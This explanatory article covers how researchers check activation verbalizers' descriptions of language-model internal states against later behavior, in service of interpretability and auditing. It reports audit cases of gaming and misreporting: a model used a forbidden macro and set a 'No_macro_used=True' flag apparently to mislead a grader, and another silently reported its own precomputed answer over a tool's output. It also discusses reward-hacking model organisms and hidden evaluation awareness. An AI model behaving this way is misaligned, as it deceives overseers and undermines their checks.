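# Checking Descriptions of a Language Model's Internal States Against Its Later Behavior

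## What does an activation verbalizer do, and why is its account of a natural state hard to check?

An activation verbalizer is a language model that takes the internal numbers of another language model as input and describes them in words. Researchers build verbalizers because a model's output can leave out much of what produced it. A chatbot may reach an answer before it writes any working, or process a request as a probable safety test without mentioning tests. A plain-English description of such states would be useful to an auditor if it were accurate. Researchers can check its accuracy fairly easily when they put the state there themselves, but checking is hard when the state arose in ordinary use. They then usually resort to comparing the description with what the model does next.

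### Activations, layers and probes

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. It holds a list of numbers for each token, and a series of layers updates that list using information from earlier tokens. An activation is the list for one token at one layer. Qwen3-8B, a small open model common in this research, has 36 layers and lists of 4,096 numbers, so a thousand-token conversation produces 36,000 activations, none of which people can read directly.

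The older way to extract information from activations is the probe, a small classifier trained on labelled activations to detect one property, such as whether the text is in French. Researchers often score probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A French probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gives the French text the higher score in nine out of ten pairs of one French and one non-French text. Probes take almost no compute to run. But Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, points out that a probe detects only the property in its training labels, so each new property needs a new probe.

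In *LatentQA* (2024), Pan and colleagues trained a language model, the decoder, to answer open-ended questions about activations. No dataset paired activations with correct descriptions, so they generated one, using questions whose answers followed from the text that produced the activations. They then tested the decoder on tasks with a known answer, such as recovering a hidden system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of a conversation). Today's verbalizers build on this work and come in two main kinds.

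### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a verbalizer that answers questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) started with a copy of the target model, the model whose activations the oracle describes. To use the oracle, a researcher runs the target model on some text and saves activations from a chosen layer. The researcher then writes a prompt that contains the layer number, one placeholder token per saved activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"

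The activations enter at the oracle's layer 1. At each placeholder, the software changes the oracle's own activation h by adding the saved activation v:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. Dividing v by its length keeps only its direction, and multiplying by ‖h‖ gives it the same length as the activation already there. Activations from different layers vary considerably in size, and this step brings them to a comparable scale. Pan and colleagues had replaced h outright, but Karvonen and colleagues found that replacement made activations grow excessively during training, so they add the rescaled vector to h instead.

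An oracle that has had no training on injected activations does poorly, so Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on about a million examples from three tasks:

- **System-prompt questions.** The target model has an instruction such as to talk like a pirate, and the oracle must answer questions about the assistant's manner or constraints from the activations.
- **Classification.** Seven existing datasets supply yes/no questions, for instance whether a statement is true.
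- **Predicting nearby words.** The oracle receives between 1 and 20 activations and must produce up to 20 tokens that came just before or just after them. This task needs no human labels, so any body of text can supply examples.

The whole procedure for Qwen3-8B took ten hours on one high-end graphics processor. Adding tasks improved the results in most comparisons.

In all three tasks, the right answer comes from readable text, such as the instruction, the labelled sentence or the neighbouring words. No training example has a right answer about what the target model was computing internally, because nobody could write that answer down, so an oracle is extrapolating when it answers such a question. Karvonen and colleagues note that they did not train their oracle to express uncertainty, and that it often answers even when its confidence is low. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026),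 in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, list hallucination and vagueness among the faults of current oracles. They changed the training data, supplied activations from more layers and revised the injection formula, but the resulting oracles were only marginally more capable, though more pleasant to use.

### Natural language autoencoders

The second kind of verbalizer trains mostly without labelled answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a verbalizer that researchers train together with a second model, the reconstructor, that learns to rebuild the activation from the verbalizer's text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed the method at Anthropic and applied it to Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

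Both halves start from the target model. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt in which one activation takes the place of a word, and writes a few short paragraphs, the verbalization. The reconstructor is a copy of the target model cut off at the layer under study. It sees only the paragraphs and must output a list of numbers as close as possible to the original. If h is the original activation and ĥ the rebuilt one, the reconstruction loss is the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between them. Researchers report it as the fraction of variance explained:

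FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the mean of all activations. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always output this mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. At an FVE of 0.7, the reconstructor's squared error is 30 percent of the squared error from always outputting the mean.

During training, the verbalizer produces candidate descriptions of an activation, and the reconstructor turns each description back into an activation. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to produce descriptions that lead to a smaller error between the reconstructed and original activations. In the same step, the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to map the descriptions to the original activations.

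This fails if both models start as plain copies, because the verbalizer has never been given a mid-network activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used a warm start. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read snippets of text and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where each snippet stops, then fine-tuned both models on these lists paired with the real activations. They concede in an appendix that the request "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. A verbalization sounds like a report of thinking at least partly because the verbalizer was first fine-tuned on another model's guesses about what a language model would be thinking.

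The warm start gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8. The loss does not reward a description for being true, and *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites early evidence that a text can identify the right activation without describing it well.

In practice, an NLA differs from an oracle mainly in that nobody asks it a question. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In five such transcripts, the verbalizations mentioned that language long before the model wrote any of it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers then looked for, and found, faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. They doubt they would have thought of the right question to ask an oracle. If they had asked one whether the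 model represented the user as Russian, the question itself would have suggested the answer.

### Why the accuracy of verbalizations matters now

Anthropic used NLAs in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before releasing them. In one training transcript from the Mythos Preview audit, the model used a macro even though the task forbade it, and put a variable named "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. The verbalizations described the variable as a trick to mislead whoever graded the task, while the model's visible output contained no such reasoning. Whether the auditor has found an attempt at deception depends on whether that description is accurate, because the wrong label alone could have more ordinary explanations.

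Such judgements will probably become more common because models are putting less of their reasoning in writing. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3 that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved much of its effort to safety work that can produce results within 6 to 18 months. One reason was a concern that reading outputs and written reasoning will reveal less as models do more of their processing silently. Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude models did, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. *Technical primer* (2026), published a day earlier by the British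 government's AI Security Institute, also warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

### Planted and natural states

Most tests of verbalizers use states that researchers have planted. In the Taboo test, researchers fine-tune a model to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever stating it. They then ask the verbalizer for the word and check its answer. The oracle of Karvonen and colleagues named the word in 21 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier tool that reads a model's internals. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave an NLA the difference between a Taboo model's activations and those of the original model, and recovered the word for most of the models they tried. A correct answer is good evidence that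 the verbalizer is drawing on the activations, since the word appears nowhere in the text.

Researchers can plant a state by training the model or, more quickly, by steering it, which means adding a vector to its activations to change what it represents or does. If the vector represents the sea, a good verbalization of the altered activation should mention the sea. Researchers can even plant the states that worry auditors most. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model built to have this trait and asks an oracle whether the model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment. The researchers ask the question with the options in both orders and average the results, in case the oracle favours whichever option comes last.

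Even when researchers plant a state in a model, they can't fully check a description of it, because they know what went into the model as a whole but not what one activation at one layer contains. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented biographies, then gave them prompts containing only a person's name and asked oracles for that person's favourite food or sport. On the open models, the oracles were right about 14 percent of the time. The fine-tuned models themselves answered over 80 percent of open-ended questions correctly but fell to near chance on reworded yes/no versions, so the activations may barely have contained the facts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had the same difficulty with a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in its reward system. An NLA at a layer just before the midpoint mentioned those flaws as a known phenomenon. An NLA at a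 layer two-thirds of the way through did not, though it often mentioned particular flaws.

Other tests rely on a fact about the input. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) takes English essays by native speakers of nine different languages and checks whether an NLA for Qwen3-8B can name the writer's native language. That language is known for each writer, but the test also assumes that the model has worked it out. The assumption is reasonable, since the information would help the model predict the next word.

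A natural state is one that no researcher planted by training, instruction or injection. Questions about natural states include which answer the model is heading towards, what in the prompt influenced its recommendation, and whether it treats the conversation as a test. When researchers say that a model "believes" or "suspects" something in such cases, they are using shorthand for information that the activations carry and that can affect the output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that they "cannot validate NLA measurements of evaluation awareness against ground truth", because a model's belief that it is being tested is unobservable. Instead, they changed the circumstances in ways that should strengthen or weaken that belief and checked whether the measurements changed accordingly.

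Asking the model does not solve this problem. When it answers a follow-up question, it can reread the whole conversation and combine clues that it had not combined at the time. Asking also works only if the model answers honestly.

Readers also can't assume that a verbalization is true. NLAs often make claims about the input text, which anyone can check, and a substantial share of these claims are false. For example, one NLA described a passage on Korean historical records as citing a particular royal chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about names and quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use both patterns as rules of thumb when they read claims about the model's thinking, but they acknowledge that they measured the patterns only on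 claims about the text. Whether the patterns also hold for claims about the model's thinking is unknown.

A verbalization can also state something true that the target model does not represent. Anthropic gives the example of an Irish user. The target model may represent several hints of the user's nationality without combining them. The verbalizer, itself a capable language model, may combine them and report that the target model has identified the user as Irish. A probe is much simpler, so it has less capacity to do this. A related worry is text inversion, in which the verbalizer recovers nearby words from the activation and answers from those, without reading any deeper state. A careful study therefore includes a text-only baseline, the score of a model that sees the transcript but no activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that such a model would do well on all five of the tests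 they used to track their NLAs during training.

### Later behavior as a stand-in

Researchers don't have a known correct description of a natural state, so they use the model's later behavior as a proxy for the truth about the earlier state. Published studies use three such behavioral proxies.

The most direct check is to compare the verbalization with the model's answer. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and a researcher verbalizes the activation at the last token of the question, before the reply begins. The verbalization mentions Sydney. If the model then answers "Sydney", the two agree. The correct answer is Canberra, but the error does not count against the verbalization, because it is meant to describe the model's internal state.

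A model's choices can help test a description of what influenced it. Suppose a user asks which of two used cars to buy and adds that a brother-in-law strongly recommends the Toyota. The model also recommends the Toyota and cites its fuel consumption, but the verbalization mentions the brother-in-law. The researcher deletes the remark and asks again, several times if the model's choices vary. If the model now recommends the other car, the remark influenced its original choice, even though its stated reasons left that out.

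The last proxy is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. A model asked when to leave home for a 9:40 train might work through the journey step by step. If a verbalization from the start of that reasoning mentions parking, and four lines later the model allows ten minutes to park, the written reasoning supports the verbalization. This comparison depends on the model writing down what it used. A model that treats a conversation as a test may write the same reasoning, make the same choice and give the same answer as it otherwise would, and then none of the three proxies can show whether a verbalization that mentions a test is correct.

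## What does agreement between a verbalization and later behavior show?

A verbalization can agree with the model's later answer, choice or written reasoning even if it isn't true. The agreement may come from a lucky guess or a good guess based on the wording of the prompt. What agreement shows therefore depends on how researchers set up the comparison and which other explanations they rule out.

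### From an activation to a score

A behavioral test has five steps:

1. The target model reads a context x, and researchers save its activation h at some token t.
2. The verbalizer turns h into a verbalization z.
3. The target model continues from x, and researchers record one thing that it does, the behavior b.
4. A judge, usually another language model, reads z without seeing b and predicts b from it.
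5. Researchers repeat this over many contexts and score the predictions against the recorded behavior.

In the example of the Australian capital, x is the user's question, t is its last token, and b is the city in the model's reply. If z mentions Sydney, the judge predicts "Sydney".

The judge's step is harder than in this example because verbalizations are loose prose and rarely contain an explicit forecast. In one test in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Claude Opus 4.8 acts as the judge and estimates the probability that a misleading hint changed Qwen3-8B's answer. It reads one verbalization, along with 48 others labelled with whether the hint had an effect. The score is the AUROC of its estimates. The labelled examples help the judge interpret an unfamiliar style, but they also let it use wording that merely correlates with one outcome. A good score therefore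 shows that z contains information about b, but not necessarily that any sentence in z states it.

Judges also make mistakes, and Bauer and colleagues found them noisy on open-ended answers. Researchers can check a judge by comparing its grades with people's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for a judge that looked for signs that the model suspected a test. Two of them graded 186 verbalizations by hand and agreed with the judge on 97 percent. This confirms that the judge grades verbalizations as a person would, but not that the verbalizations are true.

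The choice of metric also matters, because some oracles answer "No" to almost any yes/no question, even when their internal score for "Yes" is higher when "Yes" is correct. On a test of whether a model was agreeing with a user just to please them, Bauer and colleagues found that the original oracle had chance accuracy (0.50) but an AUROC of 0.83. They recommend AUROC for such questions.

The verbalizer's output also varies from one sample to the next. In the Taboo test, an oracle named the secret word 46.6 percent of the time. When Bauer and colleagues drew ten answers per item and kept the items where at least eight answers agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3 percent, but only 19.4 percent of the items remained.

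### Making the behavior reliable

A language model usually picks each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same context can lead to different behavior on different runs. Suppose a model answers "Sydney" on 70 percent of runs. A researcher who runs it only once has a 30 percent chance of getting another answer and marking a verbalization that mentions Sydney as wrong.

Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, deal with this by resampling, which means running the model many times from the same point and basing the label on the distribution of results. One of their tasks is to predict whether Qwen3-32B is about to stop reasoning. They cut its chain of thought at some point and generate 50 continuations. The label is "yes" if the reasoning ends 20 to 60 tokens later in at least 45 of them, and "no" if it continues for more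 than 200 tokens in at least 45. They discard points that meet neither condition. The labels are dependable, because a point from which the model stops in the 20-to-60-token window 70 percent of the time would be labeled "yes" less than once in a thousand attempts. The drawback is that a verbalizer's score does not cover cases in which the model could easily go either way.

A reasoning model may write for pages before it answers, and by then its state at token t may be out of date. Researchers can instead interrupt the model and force an answer, as in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026). They keep the context and the first i steps of the reasoning, add an end-of-thinking marker and the opening words of an answer, and let the model complete it. Repeating this after every step gives a series of answers A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, where A₀ is the answer without any reasoning. On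 multiple-choice questions, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, read the model's scores for the letters A to D directly and convert them into probabilities. The benchmark of Bauer and colleagues includes a task in which the oracle must predict the answer that the model would give if interrupted while reasoning.

The answer a model gives when forced to respond without reasoning can differ from the one it reaches after reasoning. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a forecasting model's answer without reasoning matched its most common answer with reasoning on only 67 percent of test questions. On the rest, a verbalization could correctly describe the model's initial leaning and still disagree with its final answer. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance which answer a verbalization should predict.

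A forced answer is also not a direct reading of h. As Boppana and colleagues note, the model can draw on activations from every layer of the preceding text, and it does a little more computation before it answers. The wording of the interruption also has some influence. Ivanova and colleagues compared five phrasings, such as "So, the answer is:" and "My final answer is:", on five hard science questions. They tracked how undecided the model was after each sentence, and the average rank correlation between phrasings was 0.62. They consider the pattern broadly robust, but with a correlation of that size, the phrasing could still affect when the model appears to settle on an answer.

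If a verbalization describes what influenced the model, as in the example of the two used cars, researchers compare how often the behavior occurs with the original prompt and with an edited one. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated this for unexpected behavior in real conversations. In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script. The model wrote that the call randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30. The model had apparently inferred the range from the original names instead of working through the arithmetic.

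Karvonen, Ong and colleagues count the claim that an edit matters as true if the edit changes the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change is at most 15 points. With 30 responses with the edit and 30 without it, the standard error of the difference is at most about 13 points. A 50-point change is therefore very unlikely to be noise, but a claim may be labeled false when the edit has a small real effect. The researchers also use language models to filter out edits that alter several things at once and behavior that shifts for no apparent reason. For example, a story's heroine may change from Sarah to Anna after almost any rewording, and a description of the model's state couldn't be expected to predict that.

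### Four claims that agreement might support

If the judge's predictions are mostly right, researchers may want to make one of four claims, each stronger than the last and requiring more evidence.

The weakest claim is that z predicts b, which requires only that agreement exceed what a constant guess would achieve. If the model answers "Sydney" in 80 percent of the test cases, a verbalizer that always mentions Sydney will agree with it 80 percent of the time. Trivial features of the text can also produce agreement. Long chains of thought are more likely to be near their end, so word count alone partly predicts when a model will stop. Ivanova and colleagues remove this shortcut by including equal numbers of "yes" and "no" cases in each 500-token band of length.

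A stronger claim is that the verbalization z predicts the later behavior b better than the text does, and supporting it requires a text-only baseline. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) call information privileged if someone can obtain it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. As a control, they give an ordinary language model the original input and the question, but no activations. On datasets from earlier verbalizer research, this control did about as well as the verbalizers or better. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues apply the same idea to prompt edits. One predictor model reads the transcript and a proposed edit, then estimates the probability that the edit will change the behavior. A second predictor can also consult a verbalizer up to five times. The researchers report the difference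 between the two predictors' scores because nobody knows the best possible score. Some effects of an edit may be impossible to foresee without running it.

The result depends on how capable the reader of the text is. A weak reader makes any verbalizer look useful. A very strong reader may predict a small target model's behavior from the transcript alone, in which case even an accurate verbalizer may add nothing. As a stricter control, Bauer and colleagues suggest training a copy of the target model on the oracle's tasks, with the preceding text as input instead of the activations. The copy could compute much the same activations as it reads that text. If it matched the oracle on every task, the oracle would add nothing as a monitor, though it could still show whether a particular activation contains a piece of information.

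A verbalizer may beat the text-only baseline without taking information about the model's state from h. An oracle may recover the user's question by text inversion and then answer the question itself. It will tend to make the same mistakes as the target model because it started as a copy of that model. A text reader from another model family would make different mistakes and could lose to the oracle for that reason alone.

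Researchers test whether the information came from h by keeping the tokens the same and changing the text before them. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, wrote pairs of problems, one complete and one with a key fact missing. For instance, one version gives a swimming pool's length and width, while the other gives only its floor area. They took a neutral phrase, such as "That means we only need to", from the model's reasoning on the complete version and inserted it into the reasoning on the incomplete version. The oracle received only the activations for that phrase. The words are identical in both cases, but the activations differ because they carry information from different earlier text. If the oracle's answers differ in the right way, they can't come from those words alone. A simpler control is to run the oracle with no activations,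 to see how much it can answer from its own knowledge.

An oracle that passes the same-token test may still be drawing a conclusion that the target model has not reached, as in the example of the Irish user. Li and colleagues trained models to reconstruct input text from activations, and the reconstructions were good enough to answer many questions about that text. An oracle that reports the missing dimensions might have recovered the words "floor area" from several sentences earlier.

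The strongest claim is that the model used the information in the verbalization. An activation can contain facts that don't affect what the model does next, so researchers have to change the activation and see whether the behavior changes accordingly. With an NLA, they can edit a verbalization to name a different rhyme word, have the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and steer the model with the difference. Researchers have to keep this experiment separate from the prediction test. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues let their predictors read activations but not alter them or the prompt, because a predictor that could alter either would be running the experiment instead of predicting its result.

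### A worked example with a yes/no state

Agreement differs from accuracy even after researchers have ruled out all the shortcuts. Suppose a model represents each user as either a child or an adult, and the behavior is whether it replies in simple words. The verbalizer reports the state correctly with probability p. The behavior matches the state with probability q, which is below 1 because the model sometimes uses simple words with adults or difficult words with children.

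With only two possibilities, the verbalization and the behavior agree when both match the state or when neither does. If the two kinds of error are independent, then:

agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, this gives 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. In 100 conversations, the expected numbers are:

| | Behavior matches the state | Behavior does not match the state |
|---|---|---|
| **Verbalizer is right** | 72 (agree) | 18 (disagree) |
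| **Verbalizer is wrong** | 8 (disagree) | 2 (agree) |

A verbalizer that is right nine times out of ten thus scores only 74 percent. A perfect one would score 80 percent, because agreement equals q when p is 1. The verbalizer is right in 18 of the 26 disagreements per 100 cases, so a researcher who counted every disagreement as a verbalizer error would be wrong about most of them.

If researchers knew q, they could correct for it by solving the formula for p:

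p = (agreement + q − 1) / (2q − 1)

Nobody knows q for a natural state, because measuring it would require knowing the state. An agreement of 0.74 corresponds to a verbalizer accuracy p of 0.9 if q is 0.8, 0.8 if q is 0.9, and 0.98 if q is 0.75. When q is 0.5, agreement is 0.5 whatever p is, so the test can't distinguish a perfect verbalizer from a useless one.

All of this assumes independent errors, and there is good reason to doubt that. An activation may contain information about the style of the coming reply as well as about the user. Suppose the verbalizer detects only the style, and reports that the model represents the user as a child whenever the coming reply is simple. Its reports always agree with the behavior, so it scores 1.0, but they match the state only 80 percent of the time because the behavior itself matches the state only that often.

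On this test, the verbalizer that only predicts behavior beats the perfect one by 20 points. It is wrong exactly when the model's behavior departs from its state, for example when the model has recognized that the user is a child but replies as it would to an adult. Those are the cases an auditor would most want to know about. A developer who picked verbalizers by agreement alone, or trained one to maximize agreement, would favor the verbalizer that misses these cases.

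### Which claims behavior can test

Agreement gets closer to accuracy as q approaches 1, and q is highest when the verbalization describes what the model is going to do. If it states that the model is about to answer "Sydney", the behavior should match the state unless something changes between token t and the answer. If it states that the model represents the user as a child, many different replies would be consistent with that claim. Behavior therefore works best as a test of claims that predict a specific outcome, preferably within a set span such as the next 100 tokens.

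One objection is that researchers don't need a verbalizer for such claims, since they can let the model finish. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues concede that anyone who can sample from the target model could run their prompt edits directly. They defend the test as a proxy, because auditors most need verbalizers for questions that no other method can answer, and a verbalizer that fails on checkable questions of the same form is unlikely to be reliable on those. This seems right about failures, but success is weaker evidence, because it carries over to the uncheckable questions only if the influences that prompt edits can reveal resemble the ones auditors are looking for.

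A claim must also be specific enough to be wrong. In one transcript that Jakkli and colleagues studied, Qwen3-32B had just arrived at −6474 and written that this was probably the right answer, and its next sentence proposed a quick check. When the researchers asked what the model was uncertain about, the oracle replied that it was uncertain about the accuracy of its initial calculation. This reply fits the proposed check, but it would also fit almost any arithmetic problem. Moving on without checking would not have shown the reply to be false, since a model can be uncertain and continue anyway. In a sample covering geometry, physics, logic and other subjects, a judge classed 49.4 percent of the oracle's responses as vague or generic.

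Whether a vague verbalization scores well depends on what researchers ask the judge to do. If the judge only has to decide whether z is consistent with b, a vague verbalization always passes. If the judge has to use z to tell apart two outcomes that are equally common in the test, a vague verbalization gives it no reason to prefer either, and the AUROC stays near 0.5, the level expected from guessing.

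The same problem affects training. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* at first penalized false claims throughout an NLA's training. False claims became rarer, but apparently because the verbalizations became vaguer and more hedged. One source text announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola University in Chicago, while the penalized one described an academic event in a "likely university setting". Limiting the factuality training to a short final phase of 50 steps made claims about the text more accurate and raised a judge's vagueness score only from 3.2 to 3.6.

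## Can a verbalization foretell the model's answer?

A prediction of the model's answer is about as specific as a verbalization can get, and when the answer is a number or a letter, we can check the prediction without interpreting it. Activation oracles have so far predicted answers poorly. Natural language autoencoders have done somewhat better, mostly when the model's answer was correct. But even an accurate prediction is weak evidence that the verbalization describes how the model reached its answer.

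### Numbers and letters

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B nested arithmetic problems and closed its reasoning block in advance, so it had to answer immediately. They asked the oracle what number the model would answer, giving it activations either for the whole prompt or only for the control tokens that open the assistant's turn.

The oracle gave much the same replies whatever the problem. For four problems whose answers were −8369, 909, 2408 and 138, it predicted each time that the model was about to produce "the number 10". When asked whether the model was planning to answer, it gave 12 for two of the problems and 123456789 for a third. It repeated these numbers even for 1 + 1.

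Jakkli and colleagues note that the oracle may have a fixed bias towards certain numbers, with the right one ranked just below them, but they did not test this rigorously. A fairer test would check whether the oracle gives −8369 a higher probability on the problem with that answer than on the others. The activations also came from halfway through the network, where the model may not have worked out the number yet, in which case even a perfect verbalizer could not have reported it.

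In the second test, the oracle had to predict which of two answers Qwen3-32B would choose. Jakkli and colleagues collected about 200 prompts on which the model reliably switches from answer A to answer B when the user hints at preferring B. They took ten prompts with the hint and ten without, and asked the oracle to predict the answer using the tokens immediately before the response. Its AUROC was 0.55. The bias toward answering "No" that Bauer and colleagues identified lowers accuracy but not AUROC, so it can't easily explain this result.

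The sample was small, however. If the figure rests on those 20 prompts, its standard error under pure guessing is about 0.13, so the test could have missed a modest real ability. On the other hand, the model answered B exactly when the prompt contained the hint, so an oracle could have scored well by detecting the hint, without reading any decision.

The same oracle predicted the next few words in a chain of thought a little better than a language model that saw only the same short piece of text. It scored 0.38 on F1, a measure of overlap with the right words, against the language model's 0.30. The gap was wider for the preceding words, at 0.45 against 0.20. Both tasks resemble the oracle's training.

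Jakkli and colleagues acknowledge that they may have evaluated the oracles wrongly or used them for the wrong things. In the conference version of their work, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), they describe the limitations as apparently fixable and recommend that every future evaluation include a run without activations.

### The answer tasks in AObench

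Bauer and colleagues tried to fix some of these faults and built a test suite, AObench, to measure progress. Its eleven tasks include one on whether the model is about to revise its reasoning, one that holds the tokens fixed while the earlier text changes, and two on the model's answers.

The first uses MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The oracle must predict which option the target model would choose if someone interrupted its reasoning and demanded an answer. This is a real forecast, but the model will often choose the correct option, so an oracle that recovers the question from the activations may be able to predict the choice by answering the question itself. Adjusting the score for chance corrects for random guessing but not for the oracle's own knowledge of the subject.

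The descriptions of the second task, "Predict Hidden Number", leave some doubt about what it measures. Bauer and colleagues' work was partly motivated by the repeated-numbers failure, in which the oracle could not identify the number the model was about to produce. Yet they define the task as predicting the numbers involved in an equation from the activations of that equation. An oracle could do that by recovering the operands, which are already in the prompt. A high score would then show that the oracle can read numbers from activations, but not that it can foretell a result.

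Across the whole suite, the changes raised the chance-adjusted score for Qwen3-8B oracles from 0.244 to 0.435. Bauer and colleagues say that most tasks improved and that no single task accounted for the overall gain, but they chart the results for each task without giving the values. A combined hallucination score, where higher is better, rose from 68.8 to 84.6 percent. It includes three other tasks besides the number task, so the rise can't be attributed to better number prediction.

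New training questions produced the largest single gain, raising the score from 0.244 to 0.310. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the target model's chains of thought in two and wrote questions about the second part that were meant to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the activations for that part. Later behavior is therefore the training target as well as the test. This training rewards an oracle for picking up whatever predicts the continuation, whether or not it describes the model's present state.

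### Two cases from Claude Opus 4.6

The best-supported forecasts from natural language autoencoders come from individual cases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated two during the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, and in both they had evidence beyond the model's output.

In the first case, a user asked the model to run code to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, although its system prompt included an instruction to report results accurately. The verbalizations suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and used that stored result instead of the tool's output.

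The reply of 491 shows that the model didn't simply copy the tool. The reply is consistent with the verbalizations, but the model could also have redone the sum after seeing 492. A verbalization that mentions 491 doesn't prove that the number came from the activations either, because the verbalizer could have recovered the problem and solved it itself.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked the account with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to a particular output. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into directions that often correspond to single concepts. A feature for "ends with 91" was active across the original problem, before the tool ran. The model's reply drew on both this early result and the tool's 492, but more strongly on the early result. The graph thus supports the claimed order of events,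 which the reply alone could not do.

The verbalizations also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave the misreported answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. This interpretation seems reasonable, but the model would answer 491 whether or not it had planned to deceive. The graph traces the source of the number but doesn't explain why the model did not mention the tool.

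The second case is the language switching described earlier. The five transcripts ended in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and the researchers searched the verbalizations for names of languages. There are many languages that could have been named, so the early mentions of the right one are unlikely to be luck.

In the Russian transcript, verbalizations mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, so that word could not have prompted those mentions. The model also still replied in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Faulty training data, discovered later, explained why the model replied in Russian.

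The researchers chose the five transcripts because the model had switched languages in them, so the transcripts can't provide a rate of false alarms. To use mentions of Russian as a warning, an auditor would also need to know how often such mentions occur in conversations that stay in English.

### Maths without written working

In the rigged-tool case, the researchers had to look beyond the answer to check the steps. A larger experiment from June 2026 tested whether verbalizations reveal such steps in general. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* cites this experiment as similar to the maths test described below.

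The researchers used public NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. They posed about 900 competition problems, roughly two-thirds from American middle-school contests and the rest from Hungarian high-school ones. Each prompt gave ten worked examples of the format and stated the problem five times, which helps the models slightly. The model had to answer immediately, so any reasoning happened in a single forward pass (one run through the layers).

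The NLA then verbalized the last activation before the answer. Five instances of Claude Opus 4.7 graded each verbalization, and the researchers took the median grade. The graders looked for the model's output, the correct answer, the problem, the solution method, the intermediate values, coherent reasoning, and any mistake that could explain a wrong output.

Gemma solved 15 percent of the problems and Llama 18 percent. Many of the others were probably too hard to solve in one pass, so the clearest results come from the 123 easiest problems. Each model solved 45 of these. The NLA for Qwen2.5 did much worse than the other two.

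| Share of verbalizations that… | Gemma, 45 correct | Gemma, 78 wrong | Llama, 45 correct | Llama, 78 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mention the model's output | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| single it out from other candidates | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| hint at reasoning that might lead to it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| look at all like a chain of thought | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

The first two rows differ because these NLAs typically end a verbalization with several candidates, such as "6" or "12" or "10", and the output is often among them. A reader who had to pick one number would have had good reason to pick the right one in about 15 percent of the Gemma cases and 23 percent of the Llama cases.

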